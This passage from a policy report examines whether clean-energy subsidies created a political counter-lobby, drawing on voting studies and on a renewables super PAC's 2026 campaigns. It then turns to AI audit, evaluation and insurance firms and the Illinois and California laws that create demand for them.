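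McCarthy and Krawczyk cite a more pessimistic estimate that losing the credits would cut clean energy construction from 2025 to 2035 by more than half. The two forecasts probably differ partly because they start at different dates. Bermel's model also leaves out the permit delays, and she expects actual construction up to 2028 to be lower than the model predicts.

### Did the industry need the credits?

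Jarrod Agen, who runs the White House's energy council, called the record construction "a carryover from the policies of the past" and said renewable energy should not have received preferential subsidies. The industry says it can compete without them. Harder cites an analysis by the financial firm Lazard that found renewables are the cheapest new source of power even without subsidies. However, the analysis does not account for how much wind and solar output varies.

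If that is true, the Inflation Reduction Act arguably paid for wind and solar farms that companies would have built anyway. In an interview for Heatmap (2026), Robinson Meyer suggested to Bermel that rising power prices might have made the act unnecessary. She replied that growing demand was now partly replacing the credits, but that investment had risen steeply after the act passed. She also said the act had funded technologies that were not yet ready to compete.

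The opposite argument is that the subsidies were meant to make solar power cheap. Governments supported the industry for decades while its costs fell, and an industry that no longer needs help is a success even if Congress ends the help abruptly. In *Trump's Big Beautiful Bill Act Has a Clean Tech Silver Lining*, Hart argues that the 2025 law could do more for clean energy worldwide than its predecessor, because it kept the credits for less mature technologies. Fervo, a geothermal company, raised billions of dollars on the stock market in May 2026.

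A company that can make money without a subsidy has less reason to defend it, which is a problem for the theory of a counter-lobby. Muresianu thinks the idea that subsidies would create their own protectors has been "mugged by reality". But such companies still need permits and grid connections, which Grumet's association is now fighting for. The association resembles the Texan wind and solar firms of 2025, which only wanted the state to leave them alone.

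It is too early to tell whether the industry will thrive without the credits, because most projects opening in 2026 still qualify for them. Projects begun after 4 July 2026 will provide better evidence, but few of them will open before 2028. If few are built, the lost credits and the blocked permits will both be plausible causes. The fairest test would compare solar farms that need federal approval with similar ones on private land that do not.

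## Whether clean energy moved voters, and the industry's turn to election spending

Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act hoped it would win over voters as well as companies. If voters reward politicians for a new battery plant, a legislator has a reason to protect the plant's tax credit even if the plant's owner never hires a lobbyist. The 2024 election was the first national test. It came only two years after the law passed, when many of the factories were still under construction.

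### Votes in counties that got factories

In *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), Miao, Finnegan and Andersson compared counties where the law had brought in private investment with counties that had received none. They weighted the second group so that, on average, it resembled the first. They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much the vote changed in each group. If, for example, the Democratic share fell by three points in the counties with investment and by four points in the others, the estimated effect of the investment would be one point in the Democrats' favor.

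The researchers found no consistent electoral reward or punishment across presidential, congressional and gubernatorial races. This does not rule out small gains in some kinds of race, because an effect that appeared in one kind but not in others would also count as inconsistent. They had considered the law a "most likely case" for winning votes, because it promised benefits soon and imposed few direct costs. Earlier studies had found that voters punish governments for major climate reforms, so avoiding punishment was at least an improvement. The paper had not gone through peer review when they posted it in July 2026.

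The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?* describes a study by political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd that looked only at factories. They compared the presidential votes of people in counties that got clean energy factories under Biden with the votes of people in otherwise similar counties. They ran three versions of the analysis on each of three samples, and all nine estimates of the effect on the Democratic vote were close to zero.

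To find out why, they interviewed local leaders and workers in two counties where Ford was building battery plants. Ford promised 1,700 jobs at the Michigan plant, or one for every 78 residents of Calhoun County. Ford and the Korean company SK On promised 5,000 at their joint plant in Kentucky, or one for every 22 residents of Hardin County.

Almost all the interviewees welcomed the jobs, but most did not think the plants depended on federal money. They credited the states, which had helped pay for land and offered the companies incentives. Many were sure that the companies had spent too much to pull out if Congress cut the tax credits. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

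Leaders of the electrical and construction unions did see the connection to federal law, but one had trouble persuading his members that the Trump administration would reverse policies that benefited them.

The Kleinman Center reports only one case of a federal legislator connecting either plant with federal support, a tweet in which Debbie Stabenow, a Democratic senator from Michigan, linked the Michigan plant to the Inflation Reduction Act. The area's Republican legislators talked instead about Chinese suppliers and weak demand for electric cars.

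Opponents of the Michigan plant had more success in elections. In August 2024, three challengers who campaigned against the incumbents' support for the plant won seats on the Marshall Township board by wide margins. The plant's neighbours could already vote there, but Ford had not yet hired most of its workers. Opponents in Kentucky had no local official to vote out because the state had bought the site more than two decades earlier.

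Two plants with the same sponsor provide little basis for general conclusions. Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the Inflation Reduction Act passed, so residents who gave the act little credit for the plant were partly right.

### Who got the credit

DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* describes three national surveys that Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley ran in 2024 to study the same problem. They compared the locations of more than 5,000 respondents with those of clean energy projects. People who lived closer to a project were more likely to know about it, whatever their party, but no more likely to credit Biden. Of all respondents, 49% thought their governor was at least partly responsible and 41% gave Biden some credit.

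Governors led Biden by 15 points among Republicans, 46% to 31%, but by only two among Democrats, 55% to 53%. Most of the overall gap therefore seems to come from Republicans who would credit a governor but not a Democratic president, and better publicity might not have changed their minds.

The publicity was still poor. The researchers collected public statements about more than 300 projects from 2022 to 2024. Biden spoke often just after the law passed but less often later, and he was more likely to credit the bipartisan 2021 infrastructure law. Business leaders commented on nearly every project and credited state and local officials more often than the administration.

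Companies had commercial reasons not to tell voters about the policy that pays them. Local officials control permits, and companies have to work with whichever party wins the next election. But the counter-lobby theory predicts that these same companies will defend the policy.

The surveys show whom people credit, which is not the same as how they vote. The president's party may still benefit if one of its governors gets the credit.

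### Where opinion did move

The best evidence that the Inflation Reduction Act changed anyone's mind comes from the economist Akcan Balkir's *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*. The act gave larger tax credits to projects in "energy communities", places that depend on fossil fuels, where a solar developer could claim 40% of a project's cost instead of 30%. One type of energy community needed at least 0.17% of its jobs in coal, oil or gas and an unemployment rate at or above the national average. Balkir compared counties of this type with counties that met the jobs threshold but had below-average unemployment.

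The counties with the larger credits gained 33% more renewable capacity than the others, or 11% more after Balkir removed projects that companies had already planned. In an annual survey of about 60,000 Americans, support for state rules requiring a minimum amount of renewable energy rose by 5 percentage points in energy communities, relative to the comparison counties. It rose by 10.5 points, from a starting level of 50%, among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party, and by about 8 points among parents.

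Support for limits on carbon emissions and for clean air and water rules did not rise in the same way, so people were probably responding to the projects themselves. Construction wages rose 7% in the energy communities, which could explain the shift among working-class Republicans. Balkir suggests that parents noticed the extra tax revenue for schools.

The two groups of counties differ in unemployment by definition, so anything else that changed opinion in places with weaker job markets could distort the comparison. Also, the survey question was about state requirements, while Congress was deciding on federal tax credits.

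Balkir's comparison could also show an increase in an energy community where support for renewables fell, if it fell more slowly than elsewhere. Nationally, the share of Republicans and people who lean Republican who wanted the country to put oil, coal and gas ahead of wind and solar doubled in six years to 71%, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center study.

His result is compatible with the finding that votes did not move. In a county with 100,000 voters, a five-point shift means 5,000 more people support a renewable energy requirement. Most of them will still choose a candidate because of party, prices or immigration. If one in 50 of them switched to the Democrats, the party would gain 100 votes, or a tenth of a percentage point, too small a change for any study of county results to detect. Some of the 5,000 may also have rewarded a Republican governor who came to the opening ceremony.

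Older projects may have had larger effects, in both directions. Balkir cites one study in which wind investment raised the Democratic vote and another in which costly wind projects in Canada caused an electoral backlash.

### A super PAC after the repeal

Republicans who cut the credits in 2025 therefore had little reason to expect voters to punish them. Some people in the industry decided to spend money on elections to make them face consequences.

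On 29 October 2025 Peter Davidson, head of the investment firm Aligned Climate Capital, called Tom Matzzie, founder of the electricity retailer CleanChoice Energy. Both men thought the trade associations had failed to respond to the repeal, according to Inside Climate News' *Super PAC Targeting Conservatives Against Clean Energy Touts Fifth Republican Primary Win*. They and about ten others pooled their money to form the Invest in Tomorrow Coalition, a super PAC, meaning a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

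Accounts of its founding differ. Canary Media's *There’s a super PAC battling anti-clean energy forces in the U.S* names Matzzie, the investor Chris Larsen and Michael Brune, a former head of the Sierra Club. Matzzie, who is now its chair, said on the Volts podcast episode *The PAC taking out clean energy opponents* that Davidson and a colleague, Brendan Bell, had started it and that he became more involved the following spring. His version is more believable because he credits other people.

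Federal election filings show that the group raised $6.78 million in the first half of 2026. *Climate Activist Money Meddles in GOP Primaries, Using MAGA Messaging* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that $6 million of this, more than 88%, came from Larsen, who made his fortune as a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple and also invests in clean energy. *Emboldened clean-energy donors eye big campaign spending* (Cama and Tamborrino, 2026) reports that Matzzie had given $50,000 and Davidson $26,500 by early June.

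People from the clean energy business ran the group, but a cryptocurrency fortune paid for nearly all of its early work. This is consistent with Olson's theory, since one rich member may pay for a campaign that helps everybody else. But the case gives little support to the idea that subsidies create a lobby with its own money. The campaign against California's Proposition 23 also depended heavily on a few rich donors.

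The industry's share may have grown later. By August the group had $20 million in pledges from renewable energy donors, and a related non-profit, which does not have to disclose its donors, had more than $10 million on hand. In *What's next after solar PAC's win against Ogles?*, Matzzie told Cama (2026) that the industry could eventually spend $100 million to $200 million on every election cycle.

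Larsen's model was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. He said it had defeated most of the candidates it opposed. The established clean energy associations instead used ordinary political committees, which can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election and usually donate similar amounts to both parties.

### Choosing targets

Nearly every Republican had voted for the 2025 law, so the group could not punish them all and looked for members who had gone further. Its organisers went through the signatures on a House Freedom Caucus letter demanding full repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act, and through public statements and floor speeches calling for deeper cuts to wind and solar. They then checked who had a primary coming up and where money might matter, using a spreadsheet that Matzzie called the "Revenge Tour Matrix".

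Ralph Norman of South Carolina helped found the Congressional Solar Caucus in 2018. In 2025 he withheld his vote from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act until President Trump promised to end wind and solar subsidies sooner. By then a solar company, Silfab, had chosen his district for a factory. The factory kept dangerous chemicals beside a primary school, and Inside Climate News reports that it became deeply unpopular. It may have helped turn Norman from a supporter of the solar industry into one of its most effective opponents.

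Most of the advertisements did not mention energy. Those against Norman called him a "MAGA traitor" and pointed out that Trump did not support him. Others called Andy Ogles, a congressman from Tennessee, "Lyin' Andy". The group tested several messages and used whichever worked best. Matzzie found Republican primaries cheap, because a few outlets such as Fox News, Truth Social and Rumble reach many of the people who vote in them.

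Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, called the silence about clean energy "a big strategic error". He thinks clean energy could win Republican support as a way to lower energy bills. A voter who turned against Norman because of an advertisement about Trump learned nothing from it about solar power, so these campaigns could influence politicians without changing public opinion on energy.

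### The primaries

The group got the result it wanted in all five Republican contests it took part in. The table draws mainly on Canary Media, Inside Climate News and Cama's (2026) *Renewable energy donors claim second win against House foe*.

| Contest in 2026 | The group's spending | Result | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Roy for Texas attorney general, May | $1.7 million against | Lost, 44.8% to 55.2% | His opponent's campaign spent $24.7 million; Roy had often annoyed Trump |
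| Mariannette Miller-Meeks for the House in Iowa, June | $125,000 in favour | Won | She was the incumbent |
| Ralph Norman for governor of South Carolina, June | $75,000 against | Came third | Trump did not support him |
| Andy Ogles for the House in Tennessee, August | $2 million against | Lost by more than 6 points | New district boundaries; an FBI investigation; offensive remarks |
| Ralph Norman for the Senate in South Carolina, August | $1 million against | Lost by 5 points | Trump endorsed and campaigned for his opponent |

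The group also opposed Dan McKee, the Democratic governor of Rhode Island, who had blamed clean energy for high electricity prices. McKee lost his primary too, but a poll showed him trailing around the time the group began attacking him.

Roy led by about 10 points in February and lost by about 10 in May. The super PAC accounted for only about 6% of the $26.4 million that it and his opponent's campaign spent, so it is unlikely to have caused most of that swing. Roy said the group had "zero impact", though as the defeated candidate he had reason to play down its influence. Norman's bid for governor is even weaker evidence, because $75,000 buys very little advertising in a statewide race.

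The group has a much stronger case for taking credit for Ogles's defeat. It outspent both candidates combined, and according to its own tracking polls, the share of Republican primary voters who had never heard of his challenger, Charlie Hatcher, fell from about half to a quarter in three weeks. Trump had endorsed Ogles, so this time the president's influence worked against the group. A fund linked to the Freedom Caucus had also spent more than $700,000 supporting Ogles.

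Ogles had other problems. Legal Planet's *Don't Mess With Solar* (2026) points out that Tennessee had redrawn his district, so many of the voters had never been his constituents. A poll in late July had him ahead 37% to 33%, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The group had paid for the poll, which covered only 400 people, 30% of whom supported neither man. It cannot show whether Ogles was on course to win before the last $700,000 of advertising.

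### November

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate in November. Grist's *What a historic ‘blue wave’ midterm means for climate action* attributes the victory partly to anger over inflation and the war in Iran. Common Dreams' *'Officially a Green Wave Too'* quotes some campaigners who called it a green wave as well, but concedes that climate was secondary to affordability and corruption. Many voters cared about energy mainly because of petrol and electricity prices.

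The Invest in Tomorrow Coalition had announced at least $15 million of spending against seven Republican House candidates and later entered more races. Its favourite result was in Indiana, where Victoria Spartz lost a traditionally safe Republican seat. Matzzie told Heatmap News (*Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap*, 2026) that the group had spent $2 million on the race, more than both campaigns combined. The reporter's search of election filings suggested that this might be true if other outside spending is excluded.

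Lauren Boebert of Colorado lost by a few thousand votes after the group spent $1.5 million. In one advertisement, the group cited her removal from a performance of the musical *Beetlejuice* and claimed that children were not safe around her.

Published counts of the group's successes differ. Two days after the election, Matzzie expected to win 12 or 13 of 18 races. Brant.One's later summary, *Solar PAC Targets GOP Lawmakers Over Clean Energy Policies*, reports 19 favourable outcomes in 23 races and total spending of $17 million. That count probably includes the six primaries. Without them, it comes to 13 wins in 17 races, close to Matzzie's figure.

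Winning 13 of 18 races would not be surprising in such a year, even if the money had no effect. If each targeted Republican already had a 60% chance of losing, and the races were independent, there would be about a one-in-five chance that 13 or more would lose. In a national wave, results tend to swing in the same direction across races, so the chance would be higher.

A fairer test would compare each race with similar ones in which the group spent nothing. If the vote in Spartz's district swung 12 points towards the Democrats and the average swing in comparable Indiana and Ohio seats was 11, the group could reasonably credit its advertising with about one point. In a race as close as Boebert's, one point might have changed the result, but so might other small influences, such as a visit from a popular senator.

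### Whether fear is enough

Matzzie concedes that he cannot prove the group changed any election result. "The point is not how many voters we moved," he told Cama. He wants other politicians to expect an expensive fight if they attack clean energy, and even a member who wins has to raise more money. He describes elections as a way to tell a story about the industry's strength, and he planned the spending to give reporters something new to write about every week or two.

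Ogles gave him some support. Before the primary, Ogles told a radio station that the group wanted to make an example of him and that his defeat would have "a chilling effect" on conservatives in Congress. We would expect to hear this if the strategy worked, but a candidate in trouble would also say it to raise money. A change in how members behave would be better evidence.

Republicans have to weigh the threat from the group against the threat from Trump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group's advertising cuts a Republican's chance of re-election by 3 percentage points if she votes to end a solar credit. If she votes to keep the credit, Trump backs a challenger and her chance falls by 15 points. She will vote to end it. But on a question that Trump ignores, such as the wording of a permit rule, she may act to avoid losing the 3 points.

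The group's choices also give members of Congress less reason to fear opposing the industry. Miller-Meeks voted for the 2025 law, but the group supported her because she had worked to soften the cuts. Other Republicans could reasonably conclude that they can vote against the industry as long as they avoid harsh rhetoric. Canary Media similarly says that some may hesitate to attack clean energy loudly without becoming any more likely to support it in legislation.

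Some of the advertising may even have strengthened Trump, the industry's main opponent. Telling Republican voters that Norman had betrayed Trump encourages politicians to obey a president who dislikes wind power, and party loyalty was one reason so few members of Congress defended the credits in 2025. The group might answer that members know who paid for the advertisements, whatever voters think.

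Deterrence also works only if politicians who do what the group wants are spared attacks. Matzzie once worked for the progressive group MoveOn, Brune ran the Sierra Club, and all seven House candidates on the autumn list were Republicans, so a Republican in a marginal seat might expect an attack whatever she does. McKee's defeat helps the group counter that expectation, because he is a Democrat. Republican allies like Miller-Meeks present a harder problem. Legal Planet asked in August what the group would do when she faced a Democrat in November, and suggested that it might stay out of such contests.

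The primaries also put few supporters of clean energy into office. Hatcher had never championed wind or solar. Roy was running for state office, so he was leaving Congress whether he won or lost.

### Making friends instead

The main trade associations did not join the effort. The Solar Energy Industries Association had just hired Tim Pawlenty, a former Republican governor of Minnesota, as its chief executive. "We're in the business of making more friends, not more enemies," he told Canary Media. Matzzie accepted that the association has to be welcome in every politician's office. The two approaches could complement each other, since a politician may be more willing to meet a friendly lobbyist if another group might otherwise fund a challenger.

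The American Clean Power Association tried to win over Trump's supporters. The New Republic's *What's Behind MAGA's Strange New Crush on Solar Energy?* describes a confidential February 2026 memo in which the association planned to work with conservative influencers. An advocacy group it had founded paid former Trump adviser Kellyanne Conway's firm for a poll, which found that Trump voters support solar. Katie Miller, who is married to Trump's deputy chief of staff, began praising solar power online and denied that anyone was paying her to do it.

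In the same month the administration let several stalled solar projects go ahead, according to Grist's *The state of solar*. It is hard to know how much the campaign contributed, because electricity bills were rising, data centres needed power quickly, and some Republicans in Congress had already complained about the blockade. The friendlier tone did not extend to wind power, so if the campaign worked, it helped only the solar side of an association that represents both industries.

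In a poll that Grist cites, 69% of Republicans supported solar power if it lowered electricity costs. That is compatible with Pew's finding that 71% would put fossil fuels first, because people can welcome cheap solar power and still prefer gas.

### Restoring the credits

The American Energy Dominance Act, a Republican bill introduced in April 2026, would restore credits that the 2025 law cut short. It had not become law by the November election. A vote on the bill alone would have tested congressional support for the credits, which no vote in 2025 did. The wind and solar lobby has shifted towards seeking incentives for manufacturing and transmission lines.

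The new Congress meets in January 2027. According to Grist, Democrats could try to bring back some of the credits, and they will have leverage because the government cannot stay open without spending bills. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Restoring the credits therefore requires either his consent or many Republican votes. Without either, it will probably have to wait for a new president.

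States can act sooner. Democrats won full control of government in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Arizona, according to election analysts cited by Grist. Pennsylvania House Democrats say they will propose bills to make solar and battery projects easier to build and to stop local governments from banning renewables. Such laws would cost taxpayers much less than a tax credit and would help developers who can already compete on price. The Invest in Tomorrow Coalition is looking ahead to the 2028 presidential primaries. Matzzie says it will first ask Republican candidates to support the industry, and that he has "no hesitation" about attacking those who refuse.

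## AI evaluation, security and audit firms and the rules that create demand for them

Some organisations could act as a counter-lobby to AI developers, as wind and solar companies do to fossil fuel companies, though few have done so. A few developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable AI models, and strict rules could delay their products or raise their costs. Other organisations test those models, audit the developers, protect AI systems from attackers or insure companies against AI's mistakes. People in the field call most of this work AI assurance. A law that requires developers to hire an outside auditor creates customers for audit firms, much as a renewable portfolio standard creates customers for wind farms.

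### Who pays for the work

Donors fund most non-profit evaluators. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, does not charge developers for its evaluations. It received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI to promote audits of AI developers similar to the financial audits of listed companies. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 and does not plan to sell audits itself. Groups funded by grants lose no revenue if a legislature repeals an audit rule. They may campaign for such rules out of conviction, but they lack the financial stake that the counter-lobby theory depends on.

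Commercial testing and security firms charge AI developers or the much larger number of companies that use AI. Irregular, which tests models for security weaknesses, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors. Humane Intelligence designs tests for companies whose AI products no standard test covers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes a Humane Intelligence client in the car industry that worried about an AI system distracting drivers. Humane Intelligence had to work out what distracted driving would look like and then build a test for it.

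Auditors and certifiers check a company's procedures as well as its software. Some are specialists, such as BABL AI, and others are established businesses, such as the compliance firm A-LIGN and the big accounting firms. Deloitte, with revenue of about $70 billion in 2025, could easily afford a lobbying campaign. But AI audits would be a tiny part of its business, as insuring wind farms is for a large insurer, and it also sells advice to companies that might dislike the rules.

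Insurers of AI risks are the newest group. Armilla sells liability cover to companies that use AI and performance warranties to companies that sell it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines insurance with standards and audits, raised $15 million in 2025.

The size of the AI assurance sector depends on which firms are counted. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* reports that Brundage thought the entire sector probably had fewer staff than the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies and employs about 800 people. A British government survey in 2024 found 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain alone, with about 12,500 employees, but only 84 of those firms specialised in it. Brundage was presumably thinking of independent specialists. His narrower count is more useful for judging who might lobby,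 because a consultancy with many other services has less reason to fight over an AI audit rule.

On either count, the developers are far bigger. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The sums given above for METR, AVERI, Irregular and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company come to about $120 million. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants tighter limits on political money, found that AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, more than these four organisations had raised for all their work.

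### Why companies buy so little of it

Companies might pay for outside assurance because customers expect it, a regulator requires it, or they fear being sued. Wahl (2026) argues in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* that none of these pressures is strong enough yet. Wahl works for Armilla, which would profit from more demand, but he draws on a report by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. Many companies underestimate what their AI systems could do wrong or do not know that assurance firms exist. Others are waiting to see what the law will require. Developers often have their own testing teams and hesitate to show outsiders their models.

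Wahl hopes insurance will help. If insurers charged less for systems that an outside firm had tested, companies would have a financial reason to pay for testing, and the results would help insurers price the risk.

Whether this works depends on the size of the discount. Suppose a hospital group pays $200,000 a year for AI liability cover and its insurer takes 15% off for a tested system, saving the group $30,000 a year. If the test costs $100,000 and must be repeated every year because the software keeps changing, the discount will not persuade the group to buy it. The group would buy the test if the insurer refused to cover it otherwise, but most insurers cannot yet insist on testing. Wahl concedes that most policies still do not mention AI and that methods for measuring the risk are immature.

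Like insurers that cover storm damage, AI insurers can exclude a risk or charge more to cover it instead of lobbying. Unlike storm insurers, they also have an interest in liability law, because companies buy liability cover only if they might have to pay for harm. An AI insurer such as Armilla would lose customers if a law protected AI companies from lawsuits, so AI insurers have a clearer reason to lobby on liability than on safety testing.

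### Illinois requires an audit

The firmest new source of demand is an Illinois law, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028 they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They must also hire an independent auditor every year.

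The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. It does not have to judge whether a model is safe. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

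Even a binding rule of this kind creates only a small market, because few companies meet both thresholds. If eight developers each paid $3 million for a yearly audit (both numbers are invented), the whole profession would earn $24 million a year. That revenue would matter a great deal to a specialist firm with 30 staff but very little to Deloitte, and it would not support political spending on the scale of the developers'.

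The Illinois law protects demand for audits even when developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's rules. They may do so only if Illinois has designated that standard as equivalent, and an equivalent standard must itself require outside audits. Congress could still pass a law that overrides state AI rules altogether.

### California makes audits official but optional

Much of the market a bill would create can disappear as the bill moves through a legislature, as happened with California's SB 813. The 2025 version would have let private bodies designated by the state certify AI products, and certified developers would have been immune from lawsuits over injuries and property damage their AI caused. Certification was voluntary, but immunity would have been worth a lot of money to a developer. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*, business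 groups and lawyers who represent injured consumers both opposed the bill.

By July 2026, the bill had dropped the immunity and proposed a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission as well. It requires a state agency to set up a process by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise, but developers do not have to hire one. If somebody sues over harm caused by AI, a developer's audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case.

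The Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to 0, compared with 31 to 7 for an earlier one, and the governor signed it on 9 September 2026. The bill had become easier to accept partly because it would now create less business for assurance firms. The governor also signed a companion law that month, AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors.

SB 813 may still help the sector to organise. The agency must hold working groups on standards, and the law names AI auditors first among those the agency should consult. Designated verifiers will report to the legislature every year. A small industry with no trade association will therefore have regular contact with officials, as American farmers did with the county agents who brought them together.

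### Promises and rules elsewhere

The other measures vary widely in how firmly they require anyone to hire an outsider.

| Measure | Must anyone hire an outside assessor? | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, the largest frontier developers, every year | From 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Designation process due by 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Some developers must; most may assess themselves | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
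| EU code of practice for the most capable models | Companies that sign promise to, with exceptions | Since August 2025 |
| UK assurance roadmap | No | Published September 2025 |
| White House accord | Six companies promised to, without legal force | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them | Pledged September 2026 |

The EU requires conformity assessments, which check that high-risk AI systems meet the law. For most of the uses that the law classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, the developer can carry out the assessment itself. Outside bodies have a larger role in products that already needed their approval, such as many medical devices. Wahl expects the assessments to create "hard demand" for assurance, which is too optimistic if he means assurance by outside firms. The EU also postponed these duties in July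 2026, so firms that had hired staff for the original deadline have to wait for the work.

Britain has tried to build up the supply of AI assurance before requiring anyone to use it. Its roadmap includes an £11 million innovation fund and support for a professional code of ethics, in the hope that better assurers will attract more customers.

The American promises could create work for evaluators sooner than any of the laws. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can see models before release, so they get far more access than a yearly review of documents would give them. But each company decides how much access to give and can end the arrangement. Evaluators who want to keep their access therefore have no law to defend and some reason to avoid a public dispute with the company.

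### Who argued for the bills

The best-known supporters of the audit rule in Illinois's SB 315 were the companies that would have to pay for the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, Capitol News Illinois reported. So did Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. The trade associations NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

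The opponents focused on the lack of auditors. In her testimony for NetChoice, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) called the audit rule an "impossible compliance obligation". Another witness said that no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models. Wisor replied that boutique evaluation firms and traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG already did this kind of work, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026).

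Both sides had a point, since nobody yet certifies AI auditors, but few firms will train auditors for a service that no law requires, so waiting for a mature profession could mean waiting indefinitely. Illinois gave the market about a year and a half to develop. California's designation process is due on the day the Illinois duty begins. It could eventually give developers a list of recognised firms, but the first designations may come too late for the first audits.

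LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House for Illinois's audit bill. New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation in which, the NYU centre writes, industry had heavy influence. Audit firms had as much to gain in New York as in Illinois. The difference was that two of the largest developers endorsed the Illinois bill.

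OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the California bills. In 2024, Anthropic had argued for developing outside testing gradually. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He wrote that the government should be able to block the release of a model that failed. The company's accompanying proposal would let the evaluator publish its disagreements with the developer's risk report. This rule, which would constrain Anthropic itself, is stronger than anything in the Illinois or California laws.

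### Fathom and the firms it brings together

Fathom, a non-profit founded to promote independent verification of AI, comes closest to an assurance lobby. It sponsored SB 813 from the 2025 version onwards, which in California means it promoted the bill and worked with the legislator who carried it. The Senate committee described it as "an entity with hopes of becoming" one of the bodies the state would designate. If so, Fathom was campaigning for a law that would have given it customers, as green firms lobby for subsidies.

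However, the comparison is limited. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers, so it was spending donations rather than reinvesting profits from an earlier policy. The sponsorship also does not show that Fathom still wants to be designated under the much weaker final law.

In December 2025, Fathom organised a briefing in Washington for staff from seven congressional committees. The speakers were Brundage, Conrad Stosz of the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Gemma Galdon Clavell, head of the auditing company Eticas. They argued that outside evaluation was practical, that the field was badly underfunded, and that existing incentives discouraged companies from taking part. They wanted shared standards that developers would know in advance. In its summary, Fathom recommends "market-driven" governance over "heavy-handed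 mandates".

That is an odd position for a group that would gain customers from a mandate. It may have been a tactical choice, since Republicans controlled Congress and President Trump opposed strict AI rules. Another possible reason is that some of the firms sell mainly to ordinary companies that use AI, so a reputation for helping business may be worth more to them than a law covering a handful of developers. Galdon Clavell told the staff that her company was already seeing more demand than a year earlier.

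The firms' own requests are closer to what one would expect from the verifiers in Europe's carbon market. In interviews with Fathom, Shea Brown of BABL AI said he would start with accreditation, because clients cannot tell which auditors are competent. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence has called for legal protection for independent evaluators. Both also want clearer standards. Accreditation would help clients but also keep some competitors out. None of these requests would make the rules on developers stricter.

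The Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends that governments secure outside assessors' access to AI systems and use their own purchasing to support the assurance sector. A government that bought AI only from independently assessed suppliers could create a large market for assessments without imposing a new duty on private companies.

Giving an interview or speaking at a briefing is much less than running a lobbying operation. Federal disclosures might reveal such an operation, but they are hard to search for one. In *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier tried to map AI lobbying from these reports and found that a single filing often bundles AI with unrelated subjects. Microsoft paid one lobbying firm $60,000 for work on AI, cloud computing, privacy and government surveillance, with no breakdown by subject. Venture capital firms and technology associations appeared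 often in the reports. OpenSecrets, the standard database of political money, has no category that fits AI companies neatly, let alone AI assurance.

A small non-profit may not appear in lobbying reports, because the disclosure law leaves out people who lobby only occasionally. There seems to be no published total for what assurance firms spend on lobbying, but that doesn't prove they spend nothing. BABL AI, Humane Intelligence, A-LIGN, Irregular and Armilla could be members of a lobby, though their public record so far consists mostly of advice about how the market should work.

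### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors fought each other in the 2026 elections, and the side that wanted stricter rules was well funded. Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, favours light federal regulation. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which launched a few months later to oppose it, consists of three super PACs and a non-profit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors.

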